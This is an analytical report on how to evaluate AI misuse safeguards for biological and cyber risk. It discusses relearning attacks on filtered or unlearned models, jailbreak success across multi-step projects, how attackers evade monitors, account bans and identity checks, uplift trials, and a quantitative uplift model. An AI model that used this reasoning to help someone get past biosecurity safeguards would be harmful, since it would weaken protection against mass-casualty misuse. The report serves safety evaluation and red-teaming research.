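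Under Google DeepMind's standard, relearning removed knowledge should take about as many resources as teaching it to a model that never had it, such as a perfectly filtered model. If that teaching costs $50, an unlearning method could fully meet the standard and still delay a funded attacker by less than a day.

The cost of relearning rises with model size. By the same formula, a model 100 times as large would take about 860 accelerator-hours, or $4,300, if it needed the same number of tokens. It would also need many accelerators working together, which takes more skill. But the number of tokens needed may change with model size, so a test on a small model can't establish the cost for a large one.

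### Whether good data are the bottleneck

O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computation is modest, writing that anyone able to run 100 updates can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and from this they infer that an attacker's collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts.

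The $200,000 probably overstates an attacker's costs, because it includes test questions written by specialists, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. But those papers are a harmless substitute for material that would help somebody build a weapon. That material may be harder to find, and a novice may not recognise which documents are accurate or important. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet understands how the effort put into a dataset affects the success of training on it.

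If finding suitable data is the main obstacle to relearning, filtering protects best against people who know least about the subject. A trained biologist could select suitable papers but may also need the model's help less. The number of training updates or dollars of computation doesn't reflect this difference. A more useful estimate would include the effort of finding and checking the data, and would be made separately for each type of attacker.

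### Same behaviour, different recovery time

Rosati and colleagues argue that removing information from a model does not guarantee slow recovery. Their argument starts from the fact that different parameter settings can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a model with only two parameters, a and b, might answer with a × b × input. A developer could remove a capability by making the answer always zero, either by setting a = 0 and b = 1 or by setting both to zero.

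The two versions can't be told apart by their answers, which contain no information about the removed task. In the version with b = 1, a small change in a changes the answer, which gives the optimiser a direction for its update. One update with a suitable step size can then restore the capability completely. With both parameters at zero, a small change in either one alone leaves the answer at zero, so the optimiser has no direction to follow and this attack never succeeds.

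In October 2026 they applied the idea to the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They changed each model's parameters without altering its behaviour or using extra training or data. Then they trained the original and changed versions of both models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates each.

| Version | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on held-out questions |
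|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original parameters | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original parameters | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed parameters | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed parameters | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The change erased the filtered model's resistance on the training questions and shrank the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models from about 15 points to 6 on questions not used in training. The opposite kind of change made the unfiltered model slower to train than the original filtered one, even though nobody had removed anything from its training data. A developer could therefore slow a model down and report a longer recovery time without making it any safer against someone who reversed the change.

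The experiment covered just one pair of models, with three runs per version that differed only in the order of the training questions. All runs used the same 100 held-out questions, so the remaining six-point gap could be chance. All runs also used one optimiser and one step size. The attack trained on test questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for more than 30 times as many updates.

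Rosati and colleagues call the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* simply an artefact of how the parameters were set. Their 293 updates can't establish this for the much longer attack that used papers as training data, and elsewhere they limit the conclusion to their own runs. The mathematical point, that the amount of information removed does not by itself determine a minimum recovery time, doesn't depend on the size of the experiment. A developer who claims such a minimum has to show that it holds for whichever version of the model relearns fastest, among those an attacker can produce with little compute. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow attackers in practice.

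### Suppression during pretraining

If a model can learn missing knowledge with little compute and data, a developer might try to make the subject harder for it to learn. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi tested this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data. After every 50 ordinary updates, they used some of the filtered documents for one update that made the model worse at predicting medical text.

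One study measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needs to bring each model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model. The attacker used the step size and schedule that worked fastest for each model.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
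| Filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Relearning took three times as long after suppression as after filtering alone in the smaller model, and about 20 times as long in the larger one. RMU hardly helped at either size. Suppression had little effect on the larger model's predictions of general text. It reduced performance in biology more than in other subjects, because biology overlaps with medicine.

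Relearning takes little compute or data in absolute terms. Training a model with 1.03 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes about 32 seconds on one accelerator by the formula above, compared with 1.5 seconds for filtering alone. At the average length of the papers used in *Deep Ignorance*, 100,000 tokens is about 16 papers and 2.09 million is about 335.

Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in one study and withstood about 300 million in another, but the studies used different subjects, models, attacks and recovery targets. Loss on medical papers can fall as a model picks up their style and vocabulary, before it has learned many facts. Glarou and Jaggi found that the suppressed model was still behind the filtered one on medical questions at the end of a longer attack, well after its loss on papers had recovered. A developer could therefore report a much shorter or longer recovery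 time for the same model by choosing a different target.

### Filtering in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, studied protein language models, for which an attacker can easily get data. These models learn from amino acid sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict how proteins behave. Developers usually publish the weights. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The sequences came from a public database, where anyone who wanted to reverse the filtering could find suitable data.

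On average, filtering limited the models' improvement on viral proteins and had little effect on other proteins. One test compared the models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models' predictions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses, and for some other families filtering made almost no difference. An official who relied on an average over all viruses could therefore think filtering had worked on a virus it barely affected.

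The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until they performed as well as the unfiltered ones. They tested the models only at intervals, so each cost is a range. The dollar figures below assume, as the researchers did, that an accelerator costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its maximum speed.

| Parameters | Cost to recover prediction of viral sequences | Cost to recover prediction of mutation effects |
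|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1.00–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

Relearning slightly worsened the models' predictions for other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain for viral proteins. The cost rose with model size, but almost anyone could afford even the highest figure. The paper calls filtering not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data, while AISI's summary more cautiously calls it "not necessarily durable".

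These models also make it harder to count on a lack of data to hold attackers back. Whether it does depends on the subject. Virus sequences are public and come in a standard format, so training on them takes little judgement. The practical knowledge needed to make a weapon may be scattered, wrong in the sources an attacker can find, or not written down at all.

### Whether a recovered test score means recovered help

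Most of the evidence on relearning in ordinary language models comes from tests such as WMDP. A model can improve on these tests without learning any of the missing biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Three other models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. The unfiltered model scored 73% on those 405 questions and 43% on the rest.

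The experiment by Rosati and colleagues used all 1,273 questions. After training, the filtered model with its original parameters scored 45.3% on held-out questions, about the same as always choosing the longest answer would. Some of the improvement they measured may therefore come from skill at multiple-choice tests.

O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models even more ignorant. Instead, the models' scores rose on several tests. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If false documents can raise the score, a higher score after an attack doesn't prove that the attacker has restored correct knowledge.

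Even real gains on WMDP would show only better factual recall. The test doesn't measure whether a model can plan an experiment, find out why one failed or correct a user's mistake. Training narrowly on facts could restore the score without improving these skills, and could even weaken them. To check, testers could compare the relearned model's full written answers with those of the unfiltered model, much as Anthropic scored jailbroken answers against a model without safeguards. This would measure capability retention for relearning, which recovery time doesn't measure.

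The score at which researchers consider a model recovered may also be low. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* answered 53% of the full WMDP-Bio test correctly, because its developers stopped training once it passed 50%. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the jailbreak tests by Zhu and colleagues, scored 82% on WMDP-Bio. An attacker who completely reversed the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would therefore have a model that knows much less than commercial models. A filtered model as capable as the commercial ones might learn the missing material faster because it understands the surrounding science better, or it might need far more computation because of its size. The tests on small models do not show which effect would be larger.

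## From single answers to sustained help with a long project

Success rates, jailbreak prices and recovery times mostly come from tests on single questions. Building a weapon takes a long series of steps, and someone who gets a good answer to one question may still fail at the next step. To judge the risk, an official needs to know how likely an attacker is to get correct help throughout the project.

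Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards on the assumption that a non-expert needs dozens of answers over weeks or months for a long project of this kind. It based this assumption on advice from outside experts, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anthropic also points out that a capable model could help someone who runs into difficulties partway through an unfamiliar process, while a website cannot. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues similarly assumes that novices want a fixed number of requests answered each day and gain little from more. In its worked example, experts judge that three a day is enough.

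If an attacker needs dozens of answers, a jailbreak that obtains one or two adds little risk, so a developer can tolerate some leaks. This assumption fails for someone who gets a usable plan in one short session or needs only a little guidance. Anthropic adds that its protection is weaker if the attacker's approach to the weapon is one the classifiers don't cover.

Anthropic considers these threats less likely but has no confident view on the likelihood of the plan made in one session. It "provisionally" leaves short interactions out of its main analysis. It expects the classifiers to reduce these risks too, but is less sure of this. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can lead to great harm or the harm follows too quickly for the developer to react. If there are many different routes to the harm, it is also hard to write a set of test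 requests that represents them all.

### Twenty questions in a row

Even when a project needs many answers, the success rate per question doesn't determine the attacker's chance of getting them all. Suppose a project needs answers to 20 questions, and tests show that a jailbreak works on 80% of questions. If success on each question is independent of the others, the chance of getting all 20 answers is 0.8^20, or about 1%. But if the attacker has a universal jailbreak that works on either every question or none, with an 80% chance that it works, the chance is 80%. A test that averages over single questions would give 80% in both cases.

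Real projects are less rigid than this. The table shows how the result changes with other invented assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|
| One try per question, all 20 answers needed | 1% |
| One try per question, 10 of the answers available elsewhere | 11% |
| One try per question, any 16 answers enough | 63% |
| Three independent tries per question, all 20 needed | 85% |
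| Universal jailbreak with an 80% chance of working | 80% |
| The same universal jailbreak, but 5% of answers wrong and the user can't tell | 29% |

Retries matter most in this example. With three tries per question, the chance of getting an answer to any one question rises from 80% to 99.2%, and the chance of getting answers to all 20 is about 85%. If a safeguard allows unlimited retries, the length of the project therefore adds little protection, unless every attempt fails on some questions.

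Wrong answers have the opposite effect. Attackers know to try again after a refusal, but a novice may act on a plausible mistake. If 5% of answers are wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or 36%, and the universal jailbreak's 80% falls to 29%. If only 1% are wrong, the 80% falls to 65%. A small gain in a model's accuracy on single questions can more than double a novice's chance of finishing. Mistakes matter much less to an expert who notices them. The calculation underestimates the attacker's chance where a failed experiment reveals the mistake, because the attacker loses time and materials but can ask again.

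Testers have to record how many questions each person or jailbreak passes to find out which of these cases applies. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people passed the first question and four of them also passed the other seven, which works out to an average pass rate of about 53% per further question.

### The chance of being caught

A long project also gives the developer many chances to notice the attacker. Suppose a monitoring system has a 2% chance of flagging each harmful request. The chance that 200 requests all go unflagged is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. This monitor would look almost useless in a test that scores single requests, yet it would flag nearly everyone who needed 200 answers. It protects much less against shorter projects, since 40 requests would all go unflagged about 45% of the time.

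A flag helps only if the developer acts on it, but banning people at the first flag would ban many innocent users. If each of a legitimate biologist's requests has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, 200 requests produce at least one flag about 18% of the time. Waiting for three flags reduces the biologist's chance of a ban to about 0.1%. But under that rule, an attacker who sends 200 requests, each with a 2% chance of being flagged, avoids a ban about 24% of the time.

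These figures hold only if each flag is independent of the others, but a jailbreak that hides one request from the monitor may hide all of them. If the monitor always detects 2% of jailbreaks and never detects the rest, 98% of attackers escape no matter how many requests they send. Anthropic partly addresses this by rechecking traffic with more powerful classifiers, which can be slower because no user is waiting for the result. In a project that lasts weeks, a flag that comes a day late can still stop most of the work.

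The effect of a ban depends on how easily the person can open a new account. If the developer bans accounts at the first flag, an attacker who sends 200 requests loses about four accounts. Replacing them delays the attacker by four hours if each takes an hour, or by four weeks if identity checks make each take a week. Identity checks also help the developer see which accounts belong to the same person, which it needs to know to add up that person's flags. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer checks identities, suspends and warns users before banning them, and reports the worst cases to the authorities.

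Clymer and colleagues suggest testing bans separately from the other safeguards. If a developer kept banning its red team, the testers would have less time to look for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. In the main test, the developer therefore tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot use. A penalty in hours doesn't account for the chance that the police stop the attacker altogether, so in that respect it understates the protection.

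An attacker with somebody else's access may avoid the checks entirely, and banning a stolen API key affects its owner first. In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who used stolen keys in a campaign against several victims.

People can also get prolonged access without a jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Two weeks is about the minimum length of a misuse attempt as Clymer and colleagues define it. Anthropic learned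 of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

Much of a harmful project may consist of questions that scientists ask every day. In a 2025 report, Anthropic considers the possibility that an attacker could get significant help by asking about seemingly harmless topics. The company judges this unlikely because it designed its classifiers to block such attempts. In September 2026 the American broadcaster KEYT reported the company's warning that bad actors could use beneficial biology work to maintain "plausible deniability" about harmful research.

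Anthropic's pre-release checks show how much block rates depend on what a developer chooses to block. Its classifiers blocked every item from an internal trial about planning an attack, 72.3% of the items in VCT, a virology test, and 64.6% of those in WMDP, the test used in much of the research on relearning. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on VCT and WMDP because both exclude the most hazardous questions. The percentages don't measure how far somebody could get with answers to the questions that weren't blocked.

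A test that grades one request at a time can miss this kind of misuse. If each request is harmless by itself, the grader records no successful attack, even if the answers together would advance a dangerous project. Talokar and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next's average score for completing harmful tasks rose from 35.1 when they asked for the whole task at once to 72.7 when an automated attacker pursued it over several messages. The attacker could try up to ten strategies, so some of the increase may come from retries. But retries can't explain all of it, since with a limit of five strategies their attacker scored 67.8 and another automated attack scored 27.0.

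A low attack success rate on openly harmful requests is weak evidence of how much a model would help an attacker over a long project. Testers would learn more by giving a red team an end goal and grading everything it assembled. A monitor likewise has to consider a user's history as well as the latest message. This will cause more false alarms among legitimate researchers, whose histories may look much like an attacker's.

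### Anthropic's trial with a jailbroken model

Measuring success on a whole task avoids most of these assumptions about single questions. For its 2025 report, Anthropic asked 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no biology experience to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Of the three groups of eight, one had only internet search, another also had a model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Participants had up to 16 hours over two or three days, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans against a rubric.

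The group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than both the jailbreak group and the internet group. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Anthropic concludes that this jailbreak greatly reduced the model's usefulness.

The trial had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems also delayed the jailbreak group, and Anthropic gave it an extra day to compensate. The trial covered one jailbreak on one 2025 model, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others would do as badly. In the later tests by Zhu and colleagues, stronger Claude models lost far less accuracy when jailbroken, which supports that warning. The trial also covered only two or three days of planning, and left out the months of practical work that Anthropic assumes an attacker needs help with.

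### The eight-week laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which tested practical work. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in which they worked alone, without instructions, on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025. Their safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial measured the models' help without the obstacles that classifiers would add.

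The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Results on individual tasks were somewhat more favourable to the models. People with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers added afterwards, estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Success also falls quickly when a project needs several steps, from 68.8% for one core task to 5.2% for all three.

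The trial can't rule out an effect large enough to matter. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without models and 27% with them. Because so few people in either group succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% range of −9 to +6 percentage points for the models' effect on the success rate.

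Catastrophic risk could depend on a much smaller change. A study would need about 7,800 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase from one success in 1,000 attempts to three in 1,000. Finding no significant difference therefore doesn't rule out added risk, though this trial makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They typically attended 37 sessions, which makes about 850 prompts each, far more than the dozens of queries Anthropic assumed. Many would have been too ordinary for a classifier to flag. But if only one in ten had a 2% chance of being flagged, an attacker who sent the same number and mix of prompts would have gone unnoticed about 18% of the time.

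### Bad advice or unskilled hands

How long this result holds depends on why the models helped so little. If the main obstacle was manual skill, which people learn mostly by practice, better models might not change much. If the models gave bad advice, the result could soon be out of date.

There is evidence for both. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate manual techniques. People who used models more heavily did no better at growing cells. But Hong and colleagues noted that the models often gave wrong advice on one core task, and that novices may not have known enough to spot it.

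Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined that task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), using the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the original data, 56 people with access to models appeared to have requested the right materials, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt. The 12 who finished were 41% of these 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

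Some of the people who used the wrong materials might have failed at the practical stage anyway, so the 41% is only a possible success rate for people with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts, so the trial is weaker evidence about current models. We would need a new trial to measure how much more often novices succeed with the better advice.

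### Work at a computer, and newer trials

Models help novices much more when the work involves only a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a study of 57 people, novices with mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts with only the internet. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

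The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice today, but the gap could shrink as people get better at using models. The fourfold gain in accuracy also can't be used to estimate the increase in the chance of building a weapon, since the laboratory trial found no gain close to that size with models from the same period.

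Newer evidence on planning comes mainly from developers. Anthropic included two biology uplift trials in its April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of that report, participants in the virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

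Counting critical errors shows progress that a pass rate of zero would hide. It doesn't show how close anyone is to success, because a single critical error may be enough to make a plan fail. The count was also higher for Opus 4.6 than for its predecessor, which suggests that it varies for reasons other than the model's ability. A trial with novices can't test Anthropic's June 2026 claim that its next model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards.

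Laboratory trials are too slow to keep up with new models. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial, according to a post on its lessons by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. This would work only if a developer could tighten the safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't suit open-weight models.

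Even a clear result would not measure risk directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This estimate is based on judgement, but it is one of the few attempts to connect a trial result to the chance of an outbreak.

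### When the model carries out the steps

An AI agent can do most of the work in a cyberattack. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes attacks on multiple victims by the hacker with the stolen keys, people seeking money and a state espionage operator. According to the report, each campaign would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. Anthropic knows only about the campaigns it discovered, so these cases don't show how often such attempts succeed.

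An agent can often recognise its mistakes because a failed command usually returns an error. It can then try something else without the user having to understand what went wrong. In the 20-question example, three tries at every step raised the chance of finishing from 1% to 85%. An agent can make those extra tries in minutes, while a novice in a laboratory may need days to find out that a step has failed.

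An agent also makes it cheap to repeat the whole project. In the laboratory trial, about 5% of novices with models succeeded after eight weeks of work. If an agent succeeded in only 5% of runs, an attacker who made 50 independent runs would have about a 92% chance of at least one success. The chance would be lower if the same obstacle stopped most of the runs.

A single instruction can start hundreds of actions, so the number of user requests reveals little about this kind of misuse. The attacker needs a jailbreak that keeps working throughout the run. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 did, but the ones Zhu and colleagues tried on a biology research agent made the agent much less capable on average. A developer who relies on single-question tests could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

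The developer can check every action as well as every request, so an agent that takes 200 steps gives a monitor as many chances to catch misuse as a person who asks 200 questions. But the developer has much less time to respond to an agent. Clymer and colleagues allow a developer one month to correct a deployment after the estimated risk starts to rise, because their novice needs months to succeed. An agent may finish an intrusion within hours, before a slower check has flagged it. Clymer and colleagues leave threats that develop this quickly as an open problem.

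## Calculating residual risk with an uplift model

The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues treats a safeguard as a delay and calculates how much that delay lowers an attacker's chance of success. The reduction depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying. A safeguard that takes ten days to jailbreak would stop someone who gives up after a week, but would make little difference to someone willing to work for a year.

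### Inputs and equations

The model has seven inputs. In the symbols, "pre" stands for an assistant without safeguards and "post" for the same assistant with them.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f(t) | How attackers differ in the time t they invest before stopping | Threat experts |
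| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting t succeeds with no AI assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unsafeguarded assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Hazardous requests a day to an unsafeguarded assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered | Red-teaming |

Risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success:

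R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. If half of them stop at 30 days and half at 90, it is the mean of the chances at 30 and 90 days. The uplift U is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with none:

U = R_post − R_none

The paper's formula for R_none contains p_pre where it should evidently have p_none. Read literally, the formula would subtract the risk posed by an unsafeguarded assistant, so adding an AI system could never increase the risk.

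The remaining unknown is p_post, the chance of success with safeguards in place. Clymer and colleagues derive it from the other inputs:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unsafeguarded assistant makes r requests in r/Q days. With safeguards, getting the same r answers takes E(r) days longer but gives the attacker the same chance of success. For example, at two requests a day, 40 requests take 20 days. If evading the safeguards for all 40 adds ten days, the attacker's chance of success on day 30 equals the unsafeguarded chance on day 20.

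### The evasion cost curve

To measure E(r), threat experts write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attacker's project, in the proportions an attacker would need. The developer hides these requests from the people who build the safeguards so that they cannot tune the safeguards to the test. Each red-team member then tries to get as many requests answered as possible, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent.

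Testers may reword or split requests, take them in any order and combine parts of several answers. In the main version of the test, they can submit an answer for scoring every five minutes without penalty. Clymer and colleagues also describe a more realistic version that heavily penalizes each wrong submission, because a novice who acts on bad advice loses time. The developer adds time for account bans, combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the end of the test.

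A simple version of the curve is E(r) = F + c × r, where F is the time to find a first working jailbreak and c is the extra time for each request. For a strictly universal jailbreak, c is close to zero, but the last question alone took at least three hours in Anthropic's public challenge.

The model has no input for money, so an evaluator has to convert prices into time. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, $300 was more than enough to break either of the weaker models. Someone who earns $25 an hour would earn that in 12 hours, or a day and a half of work.

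### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attacker's chance of success grows by 0.01 percentage points a day with an unsafeguarded assistant and by 0.002 points a day without one. Half of attackers stop after 30 days, 35% after 90 and 15% after 365. They make two requests a day, and evading the safeguards takes F days plus 0.1 day for each request. An attacker who would do better without the assistant doesn't use it, so the chance of success never falls below the no-AI level.

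After t days with safeguards, the attacker has r answers, where t = r/2 + F + 0.1r. Rearranging gives r/2 = (t − F)/1.2, which is the number of days an unsafeguarded attacker would have needed to get as far. The chance of success in percentage points is therefore

p_post(t) = 0.01 × (t − F)/1.2, or 0.002 × t if that is higher.

With F = 6, an attacker who stops at 90 days has made 84/1.2 = 70 days of progress and has a 0.70% chance of success. Without AI the chance would be 0.18%, so the uplift is 0.52 percentage points. The table gives the uplift for each group of attackers, in percentage points per attempt.

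| Safeguards | Stop at 30 days (50%) | Stop at 90 days (35%) | Stop at 365 days (15%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.72 | 2.92 | 0.81 |
| Public jailbreak (F = 0) | 0.19 | 0.57 | 2.31 | 0.64 |
| F = 6 days | 0.14 | 0.52 | 2.26 | 0.59 |
| F = 60 days | 0 | 0.07 | 1.81 | 0.30 |

The four people who finished Anthropic's challenge took an average of about 50 hours, or six working days. In this example, a six-day delay removes only 27% of the uplift, and a 60-day delay (F = 60) removes 63%. With the 60-day delay, the assistant helps only attackers prepared to spend at least 79 days, and about 92% of the remaining uplift comes from the patient 15%.

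The time each further request takes can matter as much as the time to the first break. If it rises from 0.1 day to three hours (0.375 of an eight-hour day) while F stays at 6, the uplift falls from 0.59 to 0.34 points, nearly as much as it would if F rose to 60. A red team that stops timing at its first working jailbreak would miss this effect.

Multiplying the added probability of success per attempt by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the expected added harm per year. With five attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the model adds about 148 expected deaths a year when F = 60 and 296 when F = 6. If the developer has set a limit of 200, only the stronger safeguards pass. With three attempts a year, both versions would pass, and with ten, both would fail. The decision can therefore depend on the number of attempts, which red-teaming doesn't measure.

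Using one average evasion curve also understates the risk, because people differ in how quickly they find jailbreaks. Suppose half of attackers need 6 days and half need 114, an average of 60. The uplift is then 0.40 points, a third higher than if everyone needed 60. Clymer and colleagues allow for these differences by treating E(r) as a probability distribution.

Their safety case covers only assistants that people use through an API, but the same equation can also describe an open-weight model with knowledge removed. Relearning delays an attacker only once, because they can ask the retrained model anything. If retraining takes one day and restores the knowledge completely, the uplift in the example is 0.80 points, almost the same as if the developer had removed nothing. If finding and checking suitable training data takes 90 days, the uplift falls to 0.30.

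### Safeguards that do more than cause delay

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and concede that some are false. They argue that a developer can make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. In reality, a jailbreak may make the answers worse, the police may arrest someone the developer has reported, and some people may give up after a few refusals. Leaving out these effects makes the risk estimate conservative. In the example with F = 6, the uplift falls from 0.59 to 0.39 points if poorer answers also slow the attacker's progress by a quarter.

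Other departures from this assumption make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Laboratory work involves a lot of waiting for deliveries or for cells to grow, and an attacker can look for jailbreaks during that time. The evasion time then overlaps with the project and delays it by less than E(r). The model also assumes that safeguards don't change how long each attacker keeps trying. If attackers who lost 60 days continued for another 60, the safeguards would make them work longer without lowering their chance of success. An assistant might also raise the damage from a successful attack, but the model uses the same D with and without AI.

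Another doubtful assumption is that attackers ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards. Suppose a project needs 100 answers. Ninety take 0.1 day each to extract and the other ten take ten days each, so the uplift model gives a total delay of 109 days. An attacker who finds those ten answers in the scientific literature, at five days each, loses only 59 days. Letting the red team choose the order partly offsets this error, because testers can start with the easiest requests while a real attacker may need a difficult answer first. But the test doesn't count answers that testers find in a library instead of extracting them.

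The model also assumes a fixed number of useful requests a day, Q. Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound for Q to keep the safety case conservative. In their equation, however, a higher Q lowers the estimated risk if every request adds to the evasion cost, because the attacker then needs more requests to make the same progress. Raising Q from 2 to 10 in the example with F = 6 lowers the uplift from 0.59 to 0.27 points. The upper bound is conservative in a different part of their method, where it sets how many answers a tester can extract before the developer fixes a jailbreak. In the equation, a developer should use the lowest plausible value of Q.

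Requiring an attempt to take at least two weeks excludes quick attacks, so a developer needs a separate argument about those. The assumption that attempts are independent matters less for the average, because the expected number of successes is the sum of each attempt's chance of success, even if attempts tend to succeed or fail together. But attackers can share what they find, and if one publishes a jailbreak, F falls to zero for everyone.

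### More attackers, and different ones

The assumption of a fixed number of attempts conflicts with most other models of misuse. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) assume that AI can change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Across nine kinds of cyberattack, they found that no single factor consistently accounted for most of the added risk. If AI doubles the number of attackers and raises each attempt's chance of success by 20%, the risk becomes 2.4 times as large, but a model with a fixed number of attempts would show an increase of only 20%.

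To correct this, a developer could use a higher value of a for the world with the assistant than for the world without it. Safeguards might then reduce the number of attempts as well as slow them down, since some people may never start if they hear that the model refuses. Clymer and colleagues' equations leave out both effects, and including them would require separate evidence.

The model's single success curve also hides differences between attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends estimating uplift separately for each type of attacker. Lone attackers mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack practical skill. Organised groups can combine that information with their members' skills and equipment. Insiders may be able to bypass identity checks and monitoring, so their evasion cost could be close to zero.

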